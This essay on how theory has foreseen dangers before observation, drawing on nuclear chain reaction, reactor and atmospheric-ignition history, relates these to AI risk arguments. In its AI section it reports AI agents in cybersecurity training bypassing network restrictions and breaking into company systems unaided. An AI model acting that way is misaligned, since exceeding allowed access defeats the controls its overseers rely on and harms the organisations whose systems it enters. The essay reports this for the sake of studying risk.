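# When theory has foreseen dangers before they were observed, and what this implies for AI risk arguments

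## What it means for theory to foresee a danger

People discover most dangers through the harm they do, as when a bridge falls or patients fall ill and someone looks for the cause. But sometimes scientists or engineers work out from general principles that something could cause harm, and warn of it before anyone has seen it happen. In 1974, for example, chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, years before measurements showed a large loss. Other such warnings turned out to be wrong, as did some calculations used to declare things safe.

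This history bears on when people should act on a danger that nobody has yet observed. In *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a study of hazards such as asbestos and radiation, the European Environment Agency observed that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and easy to assign, whereas the costs of doing nothing tend to come later and be harder to assign. Governments are therefore tempted to wait. But a government that acts on every alarming theory will spend heavily on dangers that do not exist, and its precautions can also hurt people.

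### Theory first or observation first

Theory-first reasoning means judging a danger mainly from principles and models, before anyone has observed it directly. Observation-first reasoning means withholding belief in a danger until someone has observed it, or a close precursor of it. For example, a person who refuses to drive a van across a frozen lake after comparing the van's weight with the thickness of the ice is reasoning theory-first, while a neighbor who won't worry until the ice cracks under someone is reasoning observation-first.

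Observation is a useful check on theories of disaster, because plausible stories about disaster are easy to invent and a model can leave out whatever would have prevented it. But observation works badly as a check when conditions change or when the first clear observation is the disaster itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it. That record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Physicists faced a harder case during the Second World War, when they wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, by the research group AI Impacts, points out that they could not settle the question by experiment, because a bad result would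 have killed everyone.

People also disagree about how much evidence a warning needs. In *More or less precaution?* the European Environment Agency criticizes scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. Interested parties have also used the demand for strong evidence to their advantage. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who urged the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Such misuse is a reason to ask who is calling for delay, but the call may still be right, because some warnings have too little evidence behind them.

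### What a hazard prediction contains

A *hazard prediction* is a claim that a named process will or could cause some harm, made before anyone has observed that harm. For example, "the van will go through the ice" is a hazard prediction, but "something bad will happen on the lake this winter" is too vague to be one.

A good prediction is based on a *mechanism*, the step-by-step causal process that would produce the harm. On the lake, the van's weight bends the ice, cracks open on the underside, and the cracks spread until the sheet gives way. People who know the mechanism can tell where to intervene and what to look for. But a mechanism can be coherent and have nothing to do with the real world, so it also needs an *empirical anchor*, a measured quantity or tested law that supports the prediction, such as the loads that ice of a given thickness has carried in trials.

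*Extrapolation distance* is how much the predicted situation differs from the conditions in which the theory has been tested. For example, a rule for how much weight ice can hold might come from trials on hard January ice. Applying that rule to the next lake on a January morning is a short extrapolation, while applying it to the same lake during an April thaw is a long one. Doubling the load on familiar ice may be a shorter extrapolation than putting the usual load on a different kind of ice, so the distance is not always a matter of size.

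People who can't measure everything exactly can still show that something is safe with a *bounding calculation*, which sets each uncertain quantity at its most dangerous plausible value. If the van weighs two to three tonnes and the ice is 40 to 50 centimeters thick, a careful driver calculates whether 40 centimeters of ice can hold three tonnes. If it can, the ice should hold for every weight and thickness in those ranges. If it can't, the crossing might still be safe, because the van may be lighter or the ice thicker. Even a safe result can be wrong if the calculation leaves something out, such as an unknown warm current that has thinned the ice to 20 centimeters.

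A *partial test* is a safe experiment on a component, a smaller version or a precursor of the dangerous system. For example, the driver could bore a hole to measure the ice or push a loaded sledge out on a long pole. Partial tests shorten the extrapolation distance. They are also the best hope of getting the two residents to agree, since the neighbor who wants to see something may accept a crack under the sledge as evidence.

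### Scoring warnings and reassurances

A hazard prediction can be right or wrong about whether the harm exists, how it works, how large it is, and when and where it appears. Suppose the cautious resident says that the van will break through in the middle of the lake on Saturday, but it breaks through on Tuesday near the shore, where a stream has thinned the ice. The resident is right that the ice is unsafe, partly right about the mechanism, and wrong about the time and place. Knowing that the ice is unsafe is enough for a driver deciding whether to cross, but a rescue team deciding where to keep its ropes also needs to know how, when and where it will break.

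The American swine flu alarm of 1976 failed in a similar way. Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill that January and one died. The cause was a new strain of influenza resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and health officials expected a major epidemic in the next flu season. They were right that a new strain could sweep the country, as others had in 1957 and 1968, but they had much weaker support for their forecast of when this would happen. One hypothesis held that major epidemics came every eleven years, after those of 1946, 1957 and 1968. People took this to point to 1977, although eleven years after 1968 is 1979. Another held that virulent strains returned every sixty or seventy years. The government committed $135 million to vaccines and vaccinated 40 million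 people, but the epidemic never came, and the program itself led to some deaths.

A *theoretical reassurance* is a claim of safety that rests on a model and not on direct observation. A table of safe ice thicknesses is one, and it will mislead a driver who uses it on a river if its makers considered only still water. Reassurances need anchors and short extrapolations as much as warnings do, but a person arguing that something is safe has to deal with every path to harm, including those nobody has thought of, while a person arguing that it is dangerous has to establish only one and show that nothing blocks it. A bounding calculation helps to show safety only if its worst case covers every path.

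Sound evidence can also support a bad reassurance when people apply it too broadly. In *Don't Worry*, an essay on the early dismissal of nuclear chain reactions, Anders Sandberg warns against extending a negative result beyond the conditions that produced it. He suggests checking whether anyone can change those conditions, whether the result extends smoothly to new ones, and whether the supposed impossibility matters to the risk. For example, forty years of safe January crossings are good evidence that the ice will hold in January but weak evidence that it will hold in April, because ice weakens fast as it thaws.

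### Why famous successes prove little

Arguments about unseen dangers rely on a few stories. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the physicist who foresaw the nuclear chain reaction to argue that even an expert's first intuitions are a poor guide to drastic change. People on the other side cite scares that came to little, such as overpopulation or global cooling. The blogger Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, complained that one such scare proves almost nothing about AI. He then admitted that he had liked a story with the same flaw, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford ruled out chain reactions less than a day before Szilard saw how to make one. Both kinds of story show that people have been wrong in a certain way at least once, which hardly anyone denied.

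A list of successful warnings doesn't show how often such warnings are right, which matters when deciding how to respond to a new one. Suppose everyone remembers ten warnings as correct. If people issued 20 warnings of that kind, half were right, but if they issued 1,000, only one in a hundred was. The list is the same in either case, yet the sensible response to the next warning is very different. If a precaution would remove the danger completely and nothing else is known about the new warning, it is worth spending up to half the predicted damage on the precaution in the first case, but only up to a hundredth in the second.

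Selective memory makes a poor record of warnings look like a good one. Correct warnings enter textbooks, while most mistaken ones are forgotten, along with the people who issued them. Suppose that only ten of 1,000 warnings were correct. If people remember all ten but only ten of the 990 mistaken ones, half the warnings they remember were correct, compared with 1% of all the warnings issued.

Successful prevention distorts the count in the opposite direction. Suppose that of 20 warnings, 10 came true, 6 led people to remove the danger in time, and 4 were mistaken. Someone who counts only the disasters that happened will credit the forecasters with 10 correct warnings, although they identified a real danger 16 times.

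Fixing this would require a sample of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out, which is hard to get. Even a deliberate search such as AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) found its cases through the internet, friends and colleagues, and a bounty, all of which favor cases people remember. Histories of well-known predictions therefore cannot provide a success rate, but they can still show what forecasters knew, measured and assumed at the time, and whether those who were right had something the others lacked.

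### False, averted and pending alarms

When a predicted harm has not appeared, the warning has failed only if it was a *false alarm*, meaning that evidence has shown the hazard prediction to be wrong. The danger may instead have been *averted* because people acted in time, or the warning may be *pending* because the harm has not had time to appear or the evidence is still inconclusive.

Hansen and Tickner apply a strict test to alleged false alarms in regulation. An authority must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk. Swine flu meets this test, and vaccination can't by itself explain why no epidemic came, because it reached only about a fifth of Americans. Hansen and Tickner accept only four of 88 alleged cases. Their test leaves out mistaken warnings that never led to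 regulation, such as the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism. That suits a study of overregulation, but an estimate of how often warnings are wrong has to include them. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the underlying study labeled many highly uncertain risks as "real" when no one had demonstrated harm, which could hide false alarms.

A warning is hard to evaluate once people have acted on it, as happened with nitrites in bacon. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve cured meat, react in the body to form nitrosamines, a known cause of cancer. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add compounds that block the reaction. Within about a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines. Hansen and Tickner report that critics later called the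 affair one of the great unfounded health scares. The absence of a visible wave of cancers doesn't settle who was right, because producers had changed the bacon. Evaluating the warning would require an estimate of how many people would have fallen ill if they hadn't.

Mobile phones were a pending case when Hansen and Tickner wrote in 2013. Most reviews had found no harm from less than ten years of use, but tumors can take longer than that to develop, and a few small studies of longer use had reported slightly more of certain brain tumors. A pending case should come with a statement of what evidence would settle it and by when, because otherwise the warning could remain pending forever.

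Whether people were right to heed a warning is also a separate question from whether it was true. The biochemist Paul Berg chaired the committee that asked colleagues in 1974 to pause certain experiments in combining DNA from different organisms. AI Impacts quotes him as saying in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated the risks, but that they had no data to go on and prudence had been sensible.

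### Why the question matters for AI

Warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have been neither confirmed nor refuted, and much of the dispute over them concerns what theory alone can establish. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control impossible or extremely costly to regain. On evidence up to late 2025, they judged that existing systems could not cause this. Nobody could therefore test the feared event directly, and part of the case for expecting it rested on theoretical analysis. Some people conclude that governments should hold back. Casper and colleagues quote California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had argued in *More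 Is Different for AI* that some failures may be absent from all existing systems and then appear too quickly for anyone to wait for them. Events closer to what the theory describes have since been observed. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no human directing the individual steps. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe case, but it also declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

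## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1944

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nine years before anyone produced one. He saw that it might power industry or a bomb, but he had no material that would sustain it. By December 1942 the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi could predict which layer of graphite and uranium would make a reactor's chain reaction self-sustaining. Most of the progress in between came from a few measurements, and missing or incorrect measurements led to several of the period's worst mistakes.

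### How a chain reaction grows

Neutrons are particles in the atomic nucleus with no electric charge, so other nuclei do not repel them. In a chain reaction, a neutron enters a nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, and those enter other nuclei. Physicists describe the process with the multiplication factor k, which *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) defines as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation.

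Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons. If k is 0.99, about 370 are left after 100 generations and none after 1,000. If k is exactly 1, the number stays at 1,000. If k is 1.01, there are about 2,700 after 100 generations and 21 million after 1,000. A reactor at k = 1 is called *critical*.

If a source adds 100 neutrons per generation to a uranium pile with k below 1, the neutron population settles at 100/(1 − k), which is 1,000 when k is 0.9, 10,000 when k is 0.99 and 100,000 when k is 0.999. At k = 1, the population keeps growing. Someone who had only observed the pile at values of k below 1 could conclude that the population always levels off.

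### Szilard's patent

Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934 and assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret. His main example needed a particle made of two neutrons. Carbon would absorb this double neutron and release an ordinary one, then beryllium would absorb the ordinary neutron and release a double one. Each step uses up one particle and produces one, so k could never exceed 1, and any losses would lower it. He also suggested that beryllium might absorb one neutron and release two. That chain would branch, but the reaction consumes energy. In 1935 he added a particle made of four neutrons. He had no evidence that any element would do what he needed.

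One passage, which the final patent left out, came closer by describing chain reactions carried by ordinary neutrons in unstable heavy elements such as uranium and thorium. But Szilard chose these elements because they are radioactive, and radioactivity doesn't show that an element can sustain a chain reaction.

Szilard's defenders point out that the physicists who dismissed him had not read his secret application and were rejecting the whole idea of atomic energy. Double neutrons were respectable speculation, since Ernest Rutherford had proposed them in 1920. The atomic masses published at the time also implied, wrongly, that the beryllium reaction would release energy. And Szilard did write that the right material would explode if it was thick enough. The patent was therefore a reasonable guess for 1934, but it still lacked a workable fuel. A physicist who read it then would have had good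 reason to doubt that the device would work, but not to conclude that no such device was possible.

Rutherford thought that nuclear energy came only in small amounts, and he called the idea of producing it under control "moonshine", according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*. He was right about the reactions then known, but he applied his conclusion to nuclear energy in general. Szilard had asked what an unknown reaction would have to do, which at least gave people something to look for.

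Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and thought he had made new, heavier elements. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), nobody realized for about five years that he had been splitting the uranium. Szilard trusted his colleagues' interpretation and did not test uranium himself.

### From speculation to calculation

In late 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element about half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split, a process they named fission. They calculated that each split released about 200 million electronvolts, millions of times the energy of a chemical reaction. Uranium was now a candidate for the fuel Szilard had lacked, but physicists still had to find out how many neutrons each fission released.

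Within a few months of the discovery of fission, there was experimental evidence for the mechanism of a chain reaction. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of about 90 early reactors and test assemblies, describes an experiment at Columbia University. Herbert Anderson, Fermi and H. B. Hanstein put a neutron source in a tank of water and counted neutrons with and without a glass bulb of uranium oxide. The oxide raised the count, and they estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They dated their paper March 16, 1939, eight days after a Paris group had submitted a similar result.

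Two neutrons per fission do not guarantee a chain reaction, because neutrons can escape or be absorbed by other nuclei. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Only the other 0.7%, uranium-235, splits readily. In 1940, *Scientific American* published "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", in which J. Harrington answered fears that the experiments at Columbia might blow up New York, as Sandberg recounts in *Don't Worry*. Harrington described a French experiment in which the chain reaction died out in a large mass of uranium under water. The French team cautioned that this might hold only for their conditions, but Harrington reported that most scientists thought it very likely true in general.

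Sandberg notes that engineers could change two of those conditions, the material around the uranium and the uranium itself. Reed explains that the surrounding material matters because it can slow neutrons. A slow neutron is over 200 times more likely to split a uranium-235 nucleus than to be absorbed by a uranium-238 nucleus, enough to make up for the scarcity of uranium-235. Water slows neutrons but absorbs too many of them, whereas graphite and heavy water absorb far fewer. Anderson, Fermi and Szilard had already concluded in 1939 that a chain reaction could run if something slowed the neutrons without absorbing many, though they left open whether water would do. Published work therefore already gave a reason to doubt Harrington's reassurance.

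### The Frisch–Peierls estimate

Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, considered pure uranium-235 instead of natural uranium, a question Frisch raised early in 1940. Peierls had published a formula in 1939 for the smallest mass that could sustain a chain reaction, but he put no numbers into it because physicists knew the inputs only roughly, as the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* explains. For natural uranium, that mass was measured in tons, according to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020).

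A critical mass exists because neutrons appear throughout a lump of metal but escape only through its surface, and a bigger lump has less surface for its volume. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, worked it out in three steps:

- They assumed a fission *cross section*, the target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, of 10 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters). At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimeter, a neutron would then travel 2.6 centimeters on average before it caused a fission.
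- With 2.3 neutrons per fission, Peierls's formula put the critical radius at 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimeters.
- A sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

They also saw why a bomb would need fast neutrons. A reaction that relies on slow neutrons takes at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so the uranium would blow itself apart after releasing about as much energy as an ordinary explosive. With fast neutrons, the same growth takes about four billionths of a second.

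Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was far too low. Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, gives the true figure as 46 kilograms, 77 times larger, because the fission cross section is only about 1.2 barns. Frisch and Peierls admitted that nobody had measured how uranium-235 behaves with fast neutrons, and argued from theory that almost every collision would cause a fission. Chadwick suspects the influence of a Paris measurement that counted all collisions in natural uranium, not only fissions. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) is more critical and puts the assumed cross section at twenty times the value known in 1940. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, defends the guess as reasonable for its time.

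Frisch and Peierls made a second error that partly offset the first: they left out the effect of neutrons bouncing off nuclei. In their formula, the critical mass grows with the cube of the distance a neutron travels, so correcting the cross section alone would raise their estimate from 600 grams to about 350 kilograms. The true mass is much lower, partly because many neutrons bounce off nuclei and stay in the metal longer.

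Their conclusion that a bomb was possible was still correct, because a 46-kilogram sphere of the material is less than 20 centimeters across. They were right about the mechanism and the danger but wrong about the amount of material, which mattered a great deal to anyone planning a factory to separate it.

The British physicist James Chadwick caught the mistake by comparing the mistaken figure with an American measurement, which implied a cross section of only about 0.4 barns. He suspected the American figure was too low, since the nucleus has an area of about 1.7 barns, and he set up new measurements in Liverpool with Frisch. By October 1941 he was telling American visitors that pure uranium-235 had a 99% chance of producing an explosive reaction. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences judged this "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be".

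### Chicago Pile-1

Fermi's group meanwhile worked on the slow reaction, using natural uranium in graphite. They built about thirty test piles, all too small to sustain a reaction, and used them to calculate k for a pile of unlimited size. The method, which Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, sets out, was to put a neutron source at the bottom and measure how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height. For a square pile the formula is

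k = 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²)

where a is the effective width, b is the height over which the neutron count falls by a factor of e, and L reflects how far neutrons wander before something absorbs them. In one pile a was 256.9 centimeters, b was 62.74 centimeters and L² was 712 square centimeters, so k came to 1.032. That pile still could not run by itself, because it was small and neutrons leaked out.

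These piles were partial tests, and Reed traces their results through 1942. The first pile, which used impure oxide in iron cans, gave 0.87. Dried, pressed lumps of oxide without the cans raised this to 0.918, and purer oxide raised it above 1 that summer. By autumn, the best oxide and graphite gave 1.039.

The team built the final pile layer by layer in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, suppressed the reaction, and once a day the team removed them and measured the neutrons at the center. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this count. As the pile approaches a self-sustaining reaction (k = 1), the count grows toward infinity, so the ratio falls toward zero. The ratio fell from 390 at the 15th layer to 149 at the 36th and 9.5 at the 54th, and a line through these points reached zero at about the 56th. The team stopped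 building at the 57th layer. According to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), laboratories still use a similar method.

Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that one purpose of the daily measurements during construction was to avoid reaching the critical size by accident. The measurements mattered because the test piles had given a value of k that was 0.003 or 0.004 too low, so the pile became critical before it reached its planned size.

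With all the cadmium out, k in the Chicago pile was about 1.0006. The pile was controllable at that level because of *delayed neutrons*. Most neutrons are *prompt*, emitted almost instantly when a nucleus splits, but in uranium-235 about 0.65% come from the fragments seconds later, as *Nuclear fission* (2026) explains. Without those, k would have been about 0.994, too low to sustain the chain reaction. The reaction could therefore grow only as the delayed neutrons emerged, and it took about a minute to double.

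If k had passed about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone would have sustained the growth. *Time-dependent Monte Carlo in fissile systems with beta-delayed neutron precursors* (2021) gives an example of a reactor without delayed neutrons whose power grows about 20,000-fold in one second, far too fast for control rods to stop. Such a runaway could have wrecked the pile and contaminated part of Chicago, but it would not have exploded like an atomic bomb because, according to Reed, a reactor of this kind is too slow and would melt first.

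On December 2, 1942, Fermi had the last control rod pulled out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and leveled off, and according to the U.S. Department of Energy's account, he predicted every level correctly. That afternoon he ordered one more pull and announced that this time the count would keep climbing, which it did.

Accounts disagree about how long the pile then ran. A U.S. Department of Energy booklet gives 28 minutes, from 3:25 to 3:53 p.m., but a footnote in it puts the start at 3:36, which would mean 17 minutes. Reed gives the later start and 28 minutes, which would put the end at 4:04. Argonne National Laboratory says the pile took 28 minutes to reach a self-sustaining reaction. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a 16,000-fold rise, which assumes a doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes. That figure is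 doubtful, because the duration is disputed and Fermi reported a doubling time of about one minute with the cadmium fully out. The exponential rise is well established, though, because the pile's recorder traced it.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* argues more convincingly that an effect Fermi could not have known about might have pushed k up sharply as the neutrons multiplied, faster than anyone could respond. Fermi limited this risk by stopping at about half a watt, but his tests could not rule out such an effect.

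The same work went wrong in Germany. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured how far neutrons travel in graphite and got 35 centimeters instead of about 50, possibly because of impurities. The Germans gave up on graphite and depended on scarce heavy water from Norway. Their piles also had no control mechanism. Werner Heisenberg believed that a hot pile would absorb more neutrons and steady itself at about 800°C. Reed argues that he didn't account for neutrons slowing down mostly outside the uranium. No German pile ever became critical, so Heisenberg's prediction was never tested.

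### Hanford and xenon-135

The chemical company DuPont built the first large reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium, another bomb material. They were to run at 250 megawatts, while the biggest earlier reactor, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, had reached four. The physicist John Wheeler worried that some of the fragments from fission might absorb enough neutrons to stop the reaction. In *Dale Babcock's Interview* (1986), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Babcock, a DuPont colleague, recalls Wheeler's calculation that no fragment would be a serious problem if its cross section for absorbing neutrons stayed below about 150,000 barns. The largest anyone had measured was about 50,000, so the design looked safe.

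Wheeler and Babcock went to Oak Ridge to try a partial test, looking for signs of the effect when the reactor started and stopped. The operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to show it. Babcock could have insisted on better measurements, but he didn't want to make enemies. He later said he still didn't know whether that was the right decision.

The first Hanford reactor started on September 26, 1944, began to shut itself down within hours, and later recovered. In Web of Stories' *More detailed account of the Hanford problems. Fermi's agreement*, Wheeler explains how he worked out the cause in a day. He inferred from the delay before the shutdown that fission was producing a harmless substance that took hours to turn into a poison, and from the recovery that the poison itself decayed within hours. The only pair on his chart of nuclei that fitted was iodine turning into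 xenon-135. Wheeler had foreseen this kind of problem, but nobody had expected it to be so large. Babcock puts the cross section of xenon-135 at about 3.5 million barns, 70 times the previous record and 23 times Wheeler's limit.

The reactor had room for more fuel. Babcock says the design grew from 1,500 fuel tubes to 2,004, and Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, gives similar round numbers and says that power steadied with about 1,950 tubes in use. *Xenon Poisoning* notes that some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious. Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the extra tubes. Bankoff credits the engineer Hood Worthington, who wanted a margin of one third, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History credits George Graves, who acted at Wheeler's urging. Babcock remembers making the case to DuPont's manufacturing managers mostly on the basis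 of small losses that kept adding up, such as those from instrument holes and slightly thicker aluminum.

It is less clear that the reactor would have been useless without the extra tubes. Bankoff thought too little room for fuel could have left it inoperable, but Babcock thought it would have run at lower power and made perhaps 100 grams of plutonium a day at first, instead of the planned 250. With the added fuel, it reached full power in February 1945.

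## The calculation that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere

In July 1942, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer met a few theorists in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, hoped to use the heat of a uranium bomb to make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, undergo *fusion*, in which light nuclei join and release energy. The nuclei in air are also light, so Teller asked whether a bomb might start fusion in the atmosphere. If each fusion heated the nearby air enough to cause more, the reaction could spread around the world.

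Hans Bethe, who was at the meeting and later led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, told Horgan the story in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men talked at Compton's vacation home in Michigan, and Compton later recalled deciding that they needed more experiments. Bethe meanwhile calculated how often two nitrogen nuclei would react and found a reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought this soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer, but Compton never saw the calculation. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whom *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists among the physicists at the Berkeley meeting.

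### Gains and losses

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). Fusion can spread through the atmosphere only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. They calculated both rates, and wherever they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger.

They began with the energy that fusion could release. Oxygen nuclei are much more stable than nitrogen nuclei, so the main concern was a reaction between two nitrogen nuclei. That reaction has several possible outcomes, but they assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released when the two nuclei become magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). One other outcome releases more, but it is rare, and its energy leaves as gamma rays that would not heat the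 air.

Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse. The calculation therefore assumed that two nuclei fuse whenever they touch. This gives the geometric cross section, which depends only on the size of the nuclei and is about 2 barns. The more extreme version used the same value for slow collisions, although slow nuclei usually repel each other before they touch because they are positively charged.

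Each nitrogen nucleus then gains energy at the rate

gain = ½ nσvQ

where n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimeter, σ is the cross section, v is the average speed at which nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy per fusion. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. Physicists often state temperature as an energy, and the highest temperatures in LA-602 are around 10 MeV, or 116 billion degrees. At that temperature v is about 1.9 billion centimeters per second. With n at 4 × 10¹⁹, each nucleus gains about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

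Energy is lost mainly through electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. To find the rate of loss, the authors calculated the temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it. They assumed that fusion energy went first to the nuclei, which kept the nuclei as hot as possible for further fusion.

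The calculation used a "safety factor", the rate at which nuclei lose energy divided by the rate at which they gain it from fusion. If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. In cooler air, few nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, and the losses are thousands of times larger than the gains. The factor falls as the temperature rises, reaching about 1.6 at around 10 MeV, where each nucleus loses roughly 2.1 MeV per microsecond and gains 1.3.

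That margin is thin, because the gain is proportional to the cross section and a true value of 3.2 barns instead of 2 would have removed it. But no bomb came near such temperatures. Bethe (1946) put the air or water around an atomic bomb at about one million degrees, roughly 100,000 times cooler.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers hydrogen, which is scarce in air but might become common if a bomb raised clouds of steam over the ocean. It estimates that hydrogen and nitrogen nuclei would have a cross section of at most about 1 barn. In experiments that fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen, the cross sections had peaked at about an eighth of a barn. Hydrogen therefore could not add much to a gain that the paper had already exaggerated.

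### How much air a bomb would have to heat

A very small hot spot would go out at any temperature, because the fast particles from each fusion would escape before they had heated the air inside. The paper estimates that the hot sphere would need a radius of 57 meters for alpha particles to heat the air before escaping. Heating just the nuclei in that sphere to 10 MeV would take the energy of more than a million bombs like the one in the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, which released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. The paper also estimates that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would heat the air this way, so more than 100 million bombs would be needed.

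Two possibilities made this obstacle less reliable. If the nitrogen turned into carbon and oxygen instead, the sphere would need a radius of only 7 meters, with about 1/540 as much air, although this reaction releases less energy. A hydrogen bomb might also be more dangerous than a fission bomb because less of its energy would turn into radiation inside the bomb.

For bombs large enough to overcome this obstacle, the authors' argument relied on an extra source of cooling. X-rays escape directly from a small hot region, but in a larger one they are likely to hit hot electrons on the way out and take energy from them, a process called Compton scattering after the same Arthur Compton. The fire would therefore cool faster as it grew, and the authors expected it to die within a few hundred meters. They warned that even a fire of that size might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and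 radioactivity.

LA-602 is a bounding calculation, so it also leaves out several hard-to-calculate effects that would probably have reduced the energy reaching the air.

### What people knew before the test

LA-602 dates from 1946, after the Trinity test of July 1945, so press accounts such as HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) are wrong to put the report six months before the test. The Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences dates the report to April 1946, while *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) gives August 14.

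Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it is not public, so outsiders cannot check how strong the argument was before the test. Bethe said in 1991 that it had been "absolutely clear" beforehand that the atmosphere would not ignite, and that his own worry on the day was whether the device that started the chain reaction would work. Teller was less emphatic in October 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe in this respect, which gave him a reason to emphasize the earlier uncertainty.

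The idea was still in people's minds at the test. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, a senior science administrator, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire because the flash lasted longer than he had expected.

LA-602 allowed that some "less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going, and it called for further work because of the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Its geometric cross section was also not a strict upper limit, because nuclei can react far more readily than their size suggests when a collision has just the right energy, an effect physicists call a *resonance*. Bethe considered this in 1946 and found that even the strongest possible resonance would fall many powers of ten short of sustaining a chain reaction at the temperatures a bomb could produce.

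Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 left out a reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction could not have ignited the air, because it uses up a neutron without releasing another. But it did happen on a large scale, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

### Bridgman's objection and Bethe's answer

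In early 1946 the US Navy was planning to explode an atomic bomb under water. Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start fusion in the sea. He admitted that he was not a nuclear physicist, but he objected that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what will happen far outside familiar conditions, so an argument for taking even a slight risk of such a large catastrophe looked weak. He also feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence.

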